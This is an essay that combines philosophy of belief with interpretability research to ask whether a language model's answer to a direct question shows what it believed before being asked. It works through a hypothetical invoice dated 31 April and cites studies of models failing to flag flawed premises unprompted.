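# Whether Direct Questioning Reveals a Language Model's Implicit or Unactivated Beliefs

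## The question, and what happens when a language model answers one

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who want to know what a model takes to be true usually ask it directly. A direct question names a claim and asks whether it is true, how likely it is, or whether the model believes it. The answer is easy to get and to read, but it is much less clear what it shows about the model before the question was asked. A model can also work something out on the spot, in which case the question itself produced the belief.

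Suppose a user gives a model an email containing an invoice dated 31 April and asks for a summary. The model summarises the email without commenting on the date. The user then asks whether the date is possible, and the model replies that April has 30 days. Did the model already believe the date was impossible before the user asked?

The model must have had the calendar information before the user asked, since the question contained none. That is some reason to answer yes, but the model may never have applied the information to this invoice, because it could write a good summary without doing so.

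The invoice example is made up, but the pattern is well documented. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. A typical problem gives the share of a library's books that are in German as 10% and later as 20%. They gave each problem to 15 models twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. OpenAI's o4-mini reported the flaw in 4.0% of cases without the instruction and 74.2% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 11.0% to 57.4%, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3, which did best without the instruction, rose from 40.5% to 68.8%.

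Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran a version with pictures, where the user's request might refer to an object missing from the scene. Their follow-up was closer to the question about the invoice, since it asked a yes-or-no question about the particular kind of flaw. OpenAI's o3 raised 31.49% of the problems without being asked and answered 83.48% of the explicit questions correctly. Some of the explicit scores are suspect, because every picture had the flaw in question. The right answer to "is the object present?" was therefore always no, and a model that leans towards "no" would do well without looking at the picture. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.47% on missing objects and 3.30% on contradictions, where the right answer was always yes, which is about what such a lean would produce. o3 scored 96.47% and 75.36% on the same two categories, so its improvement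 is harder to attribute to a lean towards "no".

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well speak up more often. The closest later figure comes from a different test, which measures whether models act on requirements that users leave unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of these requirements in 48.3% of scenarios.

Both 2025 teams conclude that the models had the ability and failed to use it. That seems right, but having an ability is not the same as having a belief. Someone who can multiply 17 by 23 may not have believed that the product is 391 before being asked.

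### Propositions and beliefs

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, substantially revised 2023), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. The word in this sense doesn't imply doubt or reflection, so most adults believe that they have heads. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

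The invoice involves at least three propositions: that April has 30 days, that there is no 31 April, and that this invoice bears an impossible date. The first two could have appeared many times in a model's training data, but the third could not have, because the invoice is new. The three are easy to confuse because each follows so quickly from the one before.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents risks treating them as human. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys positions that range from calling talk of model beliefs a category error to defending it as literally true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests a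 way around the dispute, which is to speak of "generalized propositional attitudes", states that represent things as being a certain way and help explain what a system does, whether or not it has a mind. On Chalmers's account, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees. With this less demanding notion, we can ask whether anything inside the model represented the invoice's date as impossible before the user asked, and whether that state affected what the model wrote.

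### From the email to the answer

Text reaches a model as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or pieces of words. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) show that a tokeniser may cut "20250312" into "202", "503" and "12", so that only the day remains a separate piece. They found that models reassemble the fragments as they process them, and that larger models do so sooner. Heavy splitting was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the link between splitting and error is weak in English, German and Chinese. Neither paper tested impossible dates, but together they make it unlikely that a capable model missed the problem with an English invoice merely because it could not reassemble the date.

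The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. Chalmers relates this to a distinction from the philosophy of mind, on which beliefs that a system holds but isn't currently using would be in the weights, and those it is using would be in the activations. In the invoice example, anything the model knows about April before it receives the email must be in the weights, and how it interprets this particular date must show up in the activations.

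Attention connects tokens with one another. At each layer, for each token, the model computes a blend of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". In a model that generates text, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

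So when the model reaches "April" in the email, it can draw on the "31" just before it. The resulting activations could encode only that the invoice is dated at the end of April, or also that April 31 doesn't exist. The summary gives little indication of which occurred, because writing it requires knowing the date but not whether the date is valid.

The user's question then arrives as further tokens. The model processes them using the activations it already computed for the email, which do not change. This gives the model a second chance to relate 31 to April, now prompted by a question about possibility. We would expect a correct answer whether or not the model had already reached the conclusion while processing the email.

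The model produces its answer one token at a time. It uses the output of its final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. A single reply is therefore one sample from the many that the model could have given. Each new token can also depend on the ones before it. If the reply opens with "April has 30 days" and then says that the date is impossible, the verdict can draw on a premise that the model has only just written down.

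Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning feeds back into the model in the same way. If the reasoning before the summary mentions that April has only 30 days, the problem evidently figured in the model's processing before the user raised it, and the model left it out of the summary. Yan and colleagues found a similar gap when they told GPT-4o to put its reasoning and its answer in separate parts. The reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases and the answer in only 17.7%. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence because, as Chalmers points out, written reasoning is often an inaccurate record of the processing behind it and is likely to omit a good deal.

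A model may also fail to mention a problem in its summary because of how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. After its first training, a model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good responses, and later on responses that people have ranked, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. When asked for a summary, an assistant trained this way may provide only that. Yan and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the stronger models, which they think often recognise a problem and comply anyway.

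Another result from Li and colleagues may support the same conclusion. On their easier problems, o4-mini's output averaged 331 tokens when the problem was sound and 782 when it was flawed, although across the whole test it reported only 4.0% of the flaws unprompted. The flaws affected what the model did, but this doesn't show that it represented them as flaws, because a calculation with inconsistent figures may simply take longer to finish.

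### Looking inside before asking

Researchers can also examine the activations directly with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some feature of the text from the activations alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how this works for truth. The researcher runs a model on true sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and false ones such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations at one layer, and labels them "true" or "false" to train the probe. If the probe can then label new sentences correctly, the activations must carry information that correlates with truth, at least for sentences of that sort.

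For the invoice, a researcher might train a probe on many emails, half with possible dates and half with impossible ones, and apply it to the activations that the model computed before the user's question. If the probe classified the invoice's date as impossible, that would be evidence that the information was already there, but it would not show that the model was using it. Millière and Buckner count a state as a genuine representation only if it carries the information and guides what the system does next. Researchers test the second condition by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. The probe could also learn to detect rare strings, such as "31 April", rather than impossible dates.

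### Reporting, recalling and creating

The reply about April could have come about in three ways. The model may have already represented the date as impossible while processing the email, in which case the question only prompted it to report an active belief. It may have had the fact that there is no 31 April stored in its weights but not used it until the user asked. Or it may have stored only the fact that April has 30 days, and formed a new belief by inferring from this, after the user asked, that 31 April cannot exist.

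A single answer can combine recall with new inference. The model might recall that April has 30 days and conclude for the first time that this invoice is wrong. The user reads the same words whether the model recalled the answer, inferred it, or did both.

The difference matters to anyone trying to work out what a model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists deception among the ideas that depend on the notion of belief, as the invoice example illustrates. If the model represented the date as impossible but did not mention it, someone might reasonably ask whether it was withholding something. If the thought arose only with the question, the model had nothing to disclose. It was careless at worst, and the remedy would be to make it check its inputs.

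Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a system takes in the facts about an AI system's computations and produces a running list of its attitudes over time. His sample log, for a program playing chess, records the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. He concedes that a complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A model that believes that April has 30 days would then also believe that April has 30 days or Paris is in Peru, and the list of such beliefs would be endless. His remedies include logging only the currently active attitudes, keeping the most significant ones, and searching for those that meet some criterion.

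Logging only active beliefs keeps the list manageable, but it makes the invoice a hard case. The belief that the date is impossible belongs in the entries for the summary only if the model was representing it at that point, and the later reply cannot by itself establish that. Stopping the model at each step to ask what it believes would not help, because each question could activate the belief that the log then records.

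## Activated, dispositional and implicit belief

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this, but he believes it even when he is thinking about something else. His belief is activated (philosophers usually say "occurrent") when it plays a part in what he is thinking or doing. The rest of the time it is dispositional, meaning that he still holds it and it would become active in the right circumstances, such as when he sees a plaid tie in a shop window.

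An implicit belief is one that we attribute to someone because it follows readily from what they have stored, although they never formed or stored it. Many of the beliefs we credit people with are of this kind. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody forms those beliefs one at a time. Harry, by contrast, must have formed his opinion of plaid at some point. Philosophers also call implicit beliefs tacit, and some call them dispositional, which makes them easy to confuse with beliefs like Harry's. Psychologists use "implicit" differently, for example for the memory that helps a person relearn a list of words they can't recall having seen.

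In the invoice example, if we assume for now that a model can have beliefs, the belief that April has 30 days is dispositional until the model uses it to process some text. The belief that there is no 31 April could also be dispositional, because the training data may well include that statement, or it could be implicit in the length of the month. The length of April and the email together imply that the invoice has an impossible date. If the model drew that conclusion while writing the summary, the belief was activated; otherwise it was at best implicit.

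A model can also use a premise without drawing the conclusion. Suppose the email says that the goods arrived on 20 April and that payment is due 14 days later, and the summary gives the deadline as 4 May. To calculate that deadline, the model would have used the fact that April has 30 days, but it could still have overlooked the date at the top of the invoice.

### Having a belief and being ready to form one

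Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a person already has, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief they don't yet have once the question comes up.

Audi describes dispositions in terms of "realization conditions" and "constitutive manifestations". When something strikes a fragile glass and it breaks, the blow is the realization condition and the breaking is the manifestation. A person who believes that April has 30 days manifests that belief by saying so, planning by it, and being puzzled by a calendar that gives April 31 days. A disposition to believe manifests in forming the belief, and the person is ready to do these other things only after forming it.

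Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, illustrates Audi's distinction with an example from arithmetic. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4. Few people believed this before doing the calculation, though they were disposed to believe it. Schwitzgebel allows that the line between believing something and being disposed to believe it is fuzzy.

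A question can trigger either a dispositional belief or a mere disposition to believe, and the answer may be the same. The two differ in what happens when no one asks. Schwitzgebel mentions three signs that a person believes something they have never considered: they would readily assent to it, they would be surprised to learn that it was false, and they rely on it in what they do. A person who merely could work out that 112 is not divisible by 3 might read the opposite in a newspaper without being surprised. Likewise, a model with only a disposition to believe that the invoice's date is impossible would go on treating it as an ordinary date, and might sort the invoice between those of 30 April and 1 May.

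### Accounts of tacit belief

Philosophers needed a theory of tacit belief because people seem to believe more things than their minds could plausibly store. On a representational theory, to believe something is to have a representation of it in the mind, and Schwitzgebel shows how quickly these representations would multiply. If Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, she also seems to believe that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and fewer than 16,423,300.6. The problem remains even without the large numbers. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possible values for each, she has a billion of them, and storing just 1% would take ten million representations.

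On the standard view, a person stores a few core beliefs and holds the rest tacitly, because she can derive them quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this criterion to Daniel Dennett and cites Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) on a difficulty with it. Although a representation is either stored or not, how quickly someone can derive a belief is a matter of degree, so the criterion draws no sharp line between what she tacitly believes and what she could merely work out.

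Harman, in *Change in view* (2008, first published in 1986), accepts that consequence. He treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing for the purposes of a theory of reasoning, since the representation is either in memory or not. He treats implicit belief as a matter of degree, depending on how easily and automatically a person can infer something from what they explicitly believe. On this account, we should ask how easily the model could infer from the email that the date was impossible, rather than ask for a yes or no on whether it implicitly believed this.

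*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) sets out Dennett's later account, which has more categories. Information is explicit if the relevant part of the system contains a structured object that expresses it, such as a formula, and the system has some mechanism for reading that object. It is potentially explicit if the system could derive it. It is implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores. Dennett's "implicit" is wider than the definition above because it includes consequences that nobody could ever work out.

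Chandler doubts that logical implication alone explains anything. In an example from Dennett, four people have stored different information, but each person's information implies the same proposition about a murder in Trafalgar Square, and all four respond alike when asked about it. Chandler explains this by each person's ability to derive the answer when prompted. The invoice case is closely similar, because there too the same reply can come from quite different starting points.

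Dennett reserves "tacit" for information that a system neither contains nor implies but that helps explain what it does. A pocket calculator, for example, follows the rules of arithmetic without consulting any statement of them. Dennett also reports a programmer's remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such instruction, and the habit emerged from its other rules.

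Chandler objects that Dennett defines this notion only by example, and proposes that an organism tacitly believes that a condition holds if its behaviour works properly only under that condition and it has no mechanism for checking it. If training can give a model's procedures a function, as evolution does for organisms, then a procedure for summarising emails that works properly only when the dates are genuine, and never checks them, would involve a tacit belief that the invoice's date, 31 April, is real. This is an odd result, because the same model would be ready to deny it when asked.

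### Sums, zebras and Paris in Peru

An adult who has never multiplied 17 by 23 needs some time to reach 391, so the swift derivability criterion correctly implies that they don't yet believe that this is the product. The criterion does less well with 112, which takes only a second to derive even though the belief still seems absent. It has stranger implications for language models. A model that can produce 391 as its next token without written working would count as already believing the product, and would implicitly believe far more arithmetic than any person does.

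A stock example in this literature is the belief that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Most people have never considered the matter, but they would be astonished to see a wild zebra in a coat, and most of us would say they had believed all along that zebras don't wear them. It is hard to say what they derived this belief from. They more likely generalise from what they know about zebras, coats and who puts coats on whom than from the rule that animals don't wear clothes, which is false because some dogs wear them. Their astonishment would show that they had some prior expectation, but it could have come from a mental picture of a zebra rather than any thought about clothing.

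Disjunctions raise the opposite worry, that a criterion will count too many things as beliefs. Anyone who believes that April has 30 days can infer in one step that April has 30 days or Paris is in Peru. The surprise criterion would count this disjunction as a belief, because anyone who discovered it was false would also discover that April doesn't have 30 days, which would be enough to surprise them. The reliance criterion does better, since nobody does anything because of the disjunction that they wouldn't do because of its first half.

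According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. On this view, someone who believes *p* has ruled out every world in which *p* is false. These include every world in which "*p* or *q*" is false, so the person also believes "*p* or *q*" without having to infer it or store it separately.

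Arithmetic is a serious problem for this view. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on this view all mathematical truths have the same content, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that 17 × 23 = 391. In a reply that few philosophers have accepted, Stalnaker argues that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, so a person can believe that one sentence expresses a truth without believing that another does.

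Inconsistency poses a further problem for swift derivability. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so Schwitzgebel points out that a person with any two conflicting representations would arguably count as tacitly believing every proposition. A language model is especially likely to contain such conflicts because it learns from text by people who disagree with one another.

Whether a model relies on a proposition is a better criterion for sorting these cases than how quickly it can derive the proposition, and the two criteria give different results for the invoice. The model was one short inference away from concluding that the date was impossible as soon as it had processed the email, so it already held that belief implicitly under the speed criterion. But if everything it wrote before the question treated the date as genuine, it was not relying on that conclusion and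 did not yet believe it under the reliance criterion.

### What theories of belief make of each kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of the representational theory. In Jerry Fodor's version, believing something means having a sentence that expresses it in an inner language, ready for use in inference and planning. The sentence is in storage while the belief is dispositional, and the belief becomes activated when the person retrieves the sentence for use. Someone with only a disposition to believe something has no such sentence yet. The theory can accommodate implicit beliefs only if it also counts what a person could derive from the sentences they already have.

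Schwitzgebel thinks this addition has no evidence behind it. Cynthia might store the proposition that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, or both, or neither, and he asks how anyone could find out which. Response times are an unclear guide because they also reflect how long it takes to process the words. *Against dispositionalism*, by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, defends the representational side. It argues that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are.

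Dispositionalists explain belief in terms of what a believer is ready to do. Gilbert Ryle held that this readiness covers many different kinds of action. In his example, quoted in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will unhesitatingly say so and will agree when others say it. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* adds dispositions to have certain experiences and to draw certain inferences. On this approach implicit beliefs need no special treatment, because Cynthia has the same sort of readiness about there being fewer than 100 beers as about there being four. Activated beliefs are harder to explain, because a passing thought that plaid is hideous looks like a manifestation of Harry's disposition rather than the disposition itself. A strict dispositionalist may therefore have to deny that the thought is a belief.

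The oldest objection to dispositionalism is that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a Muscovite in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but says nothing. Many dispositionalists now respond by counting private reactions too, such as what the Muscovite says in inner speech. Stalnaker defines believing *p* as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. The model's silence about the date therefore counts against the belief only if the model had an aim that speaking up would have served. If it aimed only to summarise, we can learn very little from its silence.

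Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson ask whether attributing a belief makes sense of behaviour. Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions. These actions form a pattern if we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming, and on Dennett's view there is nothing more to her having the belief. Both philosophers accept that two incompatible interpretations may fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. The invoice could be such a case, because "it saw the problem and kept quiet" and "it never saw the problem" predict the same summary. A representationalist would insist that something inside the model determines which is right.

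Dispositionalism and representationalism may rarely disagree about what a person believes. *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) considers the suggestion that they are compatible because anyone with the right inner representations will also have the right dispositions, and one occurs without the other only in marginal or hypothetical cases. The post calls this too concessive. Language models give another reason to be wary of it, since we can't assume that a system that behaves much like a person has a similar internal structure.

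### Weights, activations and the space between them

Chalmers proposes that activations encode activated attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. This fits the representational picture well, with the weights serving as memory. But the picture suggests that the model retrieves beliefs one at a time from a store, and a model's weights don't work that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water's chemical formula is H2O and looks it up when asked. A language model has no such separate entry. Its knowledge that April has 30 days depends on weights that also serve many other purposes. Chandler notes that philosophers who define explicit representation generally want to exclude a neural network's connection weights, because information in that form can't itself take part in further reasoning. If they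 are right, nothing in the weights is an explicit belief, and "April has 30 days" differs from "there is no 31 April" only in how readily the model can produce each.

David Kirsh, whom Chandler discusses, defines explicitness by speed of access. Information is explicit if the system can get at it in a fixed amount of time, however much else it stores. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so whatever it can work out before its next token might pass this test, including stored facts and possibly short inferences.

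Editing a model's knowledge gives some idea of what its weights contain. Chalmers describes work from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an open language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the answer came back. Apart from the last layer, a middle layer mattered most. When researchers adjusted that layer's weights, the model put the tower in Rome and also advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

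The edit affected the answer to a different question, as a change of belief would, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead the edited model to the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could use the belief in either direction. The edit seems to have changed the model's readiness to continue certain phrases, together with some of the consequences. This doesn't prove that facts learned in ordinary training are equally one-sided, since the edit may be a crude imitation of training.

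Information in a model's activations is not always an activated belief. When a model summarizes an email, its activations may carry the sender's name, the amount owed and the date, but the summary may use only the amount. The model can still use the name and date to answer a later question. By the definitions above, these details are closer to dispositional beliefs than to activated ones, even though they are not stored in the weights.

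An activated belief should meet the two conditions that Millière and Buckner set for a genuine representation, which are that the system carries the information and that it uses it. Chalmers illustrates both with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could tell from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square, which showed that the information was there. When researchers changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile, which showed that it used the information.

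Some systems also keep beliefs somewhere other than weights or activations. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which are programs built around a language model. The agents they describe live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each keeps a running file of its observations in ordinary sentences. When an agent makes a plan, the program feeds the relevant sentences to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the sentences in the file the best candidates for the agent's beliefs, so, unusually, the candidate beliefs can be read from a list. A belief of this kind would be dispositional while stored in the file and could become activated when the program passes it to the model.

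### Whether models have beliefs at all

The simplest argument that language models have beliefs is that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects this as too quick. Something can contain information without knowing it, as a dictionary does, or snow with tracks that show which animals have passed.

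Hofweber and colleagues' own worry applies even if a model's internal states do represent the world. Truth is the standard by which beliefs succeed or fail. If I falsely imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with my imagining, but a belief with the same content would be mistaken. After pretraining, a model's internal states do their job if they help to predict text, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a model that has formed an accurate picture of the world in order to predict text, because a false picture that predicted the text better would do that job better.

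Hofweber and colleagues argue that later training on people's ratings can change the standard for a model's internal states by making truthfulness part of what those states are for. A fully trained assistant could then have beliefs even if the model it was built from had none. The argument is promising, but raters can only reward what they take to be true, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so it isn't obvious that the resulting standard is truth rather than approval. Chalmers suggests that the initial training to predict text may do more than Hofweber and colleagues allow, since predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs.

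More systems qualify as believers under theories that put less weight on inner structure. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) lists computers and robots, along with animals and infants, as cases where people dispute whether to attribute beliefs. His own test is whether treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. One of the Smallville agents had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the goal, and that such agents also qualify as believers under dispositionalist theories concerned only with behaviour and thought. If belief also requires a disposition to have conscious experiences, an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline case. Their argument doesn't automatically apply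 to a model that summarises one email, because that model has no such record of plans and observations.

Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) describes a category between belief and mere information. Subdoxastic states help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves, such as the states involved in turning signals from the eyes into a judgement of distance. Beliefs, by contrast, are accessible to consciousness and can combine freely with other beliefs in inference. Whether a model has anything like conscious access is as disputed as whether it has a mind, but its capacity for inference is easier to study. The edited GPT-J combined the tower's new location with a question about travel but failed to produce it when the question ran in the other direction, so by Stich's inference criterion the edited information falls somewhere between a belief and a subdoxastic state.

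Another common objection is that models are unreliable and often give wrong answers. Chalmers replies that people do too, and that a model that stably gives the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. When a model's answer changes with the prompt, he suggests treating it like a person who is in between believing and not believing. A further objection is that an account of the computations could in principle predict everything a model does. He answers that such an account might be incomprehensible to us and wouldn't tell us why the model acts as it does.

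Much of this argument doesn't apply to Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. Schwitzgebel has proposed something similar called "belief\*", which Chalmers describes as a version of belief redesigned to avoid questions about consciousness. But we claim less about a model when we attribute a generalised attitude to it. A thermostat has generalised attitudes too, so showing that a model has one about the invoice doesn't show that it kept something from the user in the way a person might.

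### The possible states and the evidence for each

The table uses "belief" in this generalised sense.

| State | In the invoice example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activated belief | While writing the summary, the model represents the date as impossible, and this affects its processing | Activations from before the question carry the information, and altering them changes what the model writes; or the model mentions the problem unprompted in its reasoning |
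| Information present but not in use | The activations distinguish the date from a possible one, but nothing the model writes depends on the difference | A probe detects the difference before the question, and altering the activations leaves the summary as it was |
| Dispositional belief | The weights supply the fact that April has 30 days, but the model isn't using it | The model gives the right answer under many wordings that don't supply it, and uses the fact in unrelated tasks such as working out deadlines |
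| Implicit belief | The model never stored "there is no 31 April", but its behaviour already fits it | Without being asked, the model avoids 31 April when it plans a schedule; separating this from a stored belief would take evidence about what training put into the weights |
| Disposition to believe | The model treats the invoice's date as genuine until the question arrives, then works out that it is impossible | Activations from before the question show no sign of the conclusion, earlier output relies on the date, and the right answer appears only after the question |
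| No belief either way | The model has no settled view of the date, even when asked | Its verdict changes with small changes in wording or from one sample to the next |

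## Credence and salience

Credence is the degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Salience is how much a proposition figures in current processing. Either can be high while the other is low, as when a model is nearly certain of something that plays no part in what it is doing, or works at length on a claim that it thinks is probably false.

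| | High salience | Low salience |
|---|---|---|
| High credence | A user asks for an error check, and the model writes that the invoice's date, 31 April, does not exist | The model translates a poem and makes no use of the fact that April has 30 days, though it would give that fact 0.99 if someone asked |
| Low credence | A user asks whether the invoice is a forgery, and the model goes through the signs and puts the chance at 0.05 | The model has no reason to think that the supplier keeps bees, and nothing in the email raises the matter |

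Clarke (2022), in *Credences are degrees of belief*, treats credence as a technical generalisation of belief, much as an ellipse generalises a circle. Clarke thinks credence often accompanies confidence but is distinct from it. The difference matters little for the invoice, so "credence" here means confidence.

Credences obey rules that salience does not. Rational credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, so one falls when the other rises. Salience can rise for both at once, because a model working out whether a date is possible has to consider both answers. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also point out that it would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But a sailor could spend the morning thinking about whether it is sunny and windy, and never about whether it is sunny.

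### What a question does to salience

Asking "Is 31 April a possible date?" makes the proposition salient, because the model has to consider it to answer. The answer can still be a fair measure of the model's credence, but it doesn't show whether the proposition was salient before the question. Similarly, a passenger who asks the driver what the speed limit is learns whether the driver knows it, but not whether the driver had been paying attention to it.

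Suppose a model that had already registered the problem would answer "impossible" 98% of the time, and one that hadn't would do so 97% of the time because the inference is so easy. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after hearing "impossible", raise the probability that the model had registered the problem from 50% to only 50.3%, so the answer is almost no evidence about what was salient earlier.

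### Two figures for the invoice

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give a model the email and ask how likely it is that the date is impossible. The model answers 0.97. In a separate condition, they ask only for a summary of the email, 100 times, and 4 of the summaries mention the date problem.

The 0.97 estimates the model's credence after a question has named the proposition. It depends on the question's wording and on whether the researchers use the number the model states or the probability it assigns to the word "yes". It does not show that the model had a credence of 0.97, or any credence, while writing a summary.

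The 4% estimates how often this model, with this prompt and these sampling settings, mentions the problem in a summary. With only 100 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 10%. The figure is not a credence, so it doesn't conflict with the 0.97. It is also only an indirect guide to salience, because a model mentions a problem only if it registers the problem and then includes it in the summary:

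mention rate = (chance of registering the problem) × (chance of including it, once registered)

The mention rate sets only a minimum for how often the model registers the problem. A model would mention the problem in 4 summaries out of 100 if it registered it 4% of the time and always included it, or if it registered it 80% of the time and included it in one out of 20 of those cases.

The prompt is the same in all 100 runs, so the activations that the model computes for the email are also the same, apart from small numerical differences. Whatever the model registers while reading, it registers in every run, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it noticed the problem in 4 runs and missed it in 96. The runs diverge only when the software starts drawing the words of the summary. In 4 of them, the draw might have led the model to write the date out in full and then comment on it.

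Omitting a problem from a summary is stronger evidence against salience when the model usually includes the problems it registers. Suppose again that the model is equally likely to have registered the problem or not. If it includes 90% of the problems it registers, the omission lowers the chance that it registered this one from 50% to 9%. If it includes 5%, the chance falls only to 49%.

The inclusion rate is hard to measure. In Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's answers raised flaws about 43% as often as its reasoning did. Those flaws got in the way of the requested task, and a model has less reason to mention a date in a summary. Telling the model to report every problem would raise the inclusion rate, but it would also make the model look for problems. An email odd enough to look like a test could have the same effect.

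Mentioning a possibility often doesn't imply high credence in it either. A model might warn of fraud in 60 out of 100 summaries while giving fraud a probability of 0.1, because missing a fraud does much more harm than giving a needless warning.

### When someone raises a possibility of error

Salience may also affect credence, or how a believer uses it. Nagel (2010), in *Knowledge Ascription and the Psychological Consequences of Thinking about Errors*, reports that epistemologists generally agree that people become stricter about what counts as knowledge when someone mentions a possible error, even one that hasn't occurred, but disagree about why.

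Suppose the model gives a credence of 0.96 that the supplier mistyped the invoice's date. The user then asks whether the supplier's software might use "31 April" as a code for end-of-month adjustments. This question could change at least three things.

It could lower the credence, say to 0.90. Nagel attributes this kind of explanation to Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne, who appeal to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. They think people who become stricter in such cases are making a mistake. Nagel argues against the availability explanation and sketches a rival psychological account.

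The user's question could leave the model's credence at 0.96 but remove its belief that the date was a typing error. This is possible on what *Belief and Credence* (2019) calls a credence-first view, on which believing something is, for example, having a credence in it above some threshold. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, discuss a version in which the threshold varies with practical factors. If the question raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98, the model would lose the belief with no change in its confidence. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, in a somewhat different way. These proposals are mainly about practical matters such as the consequences of being wrong, so they would have to be extended to cover salience alone.

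Or it could change only what the model takes into account. *Belief and Credence* defends dualism, the view that belief and credence are separate attitudes and neither reduces to the other. A dualist can say that the model keeps both its belief and its credence but stops treating the matter as settled. The model might then recommend asking the supplier before correcting the date.

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by asking the model for a probability, a flat verdict and a plan, with and without the remark about codes. On the first account, the probability falls. On the second, the probability stays the same and the verdict changes. On the third, only the plan changes. But the remark is also evidence, since people seldom bring up accounting codes for no reason, so a fall in credence might be a sensible response to it. A good test would need a control that mentions codes without suggesting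 that they apply.

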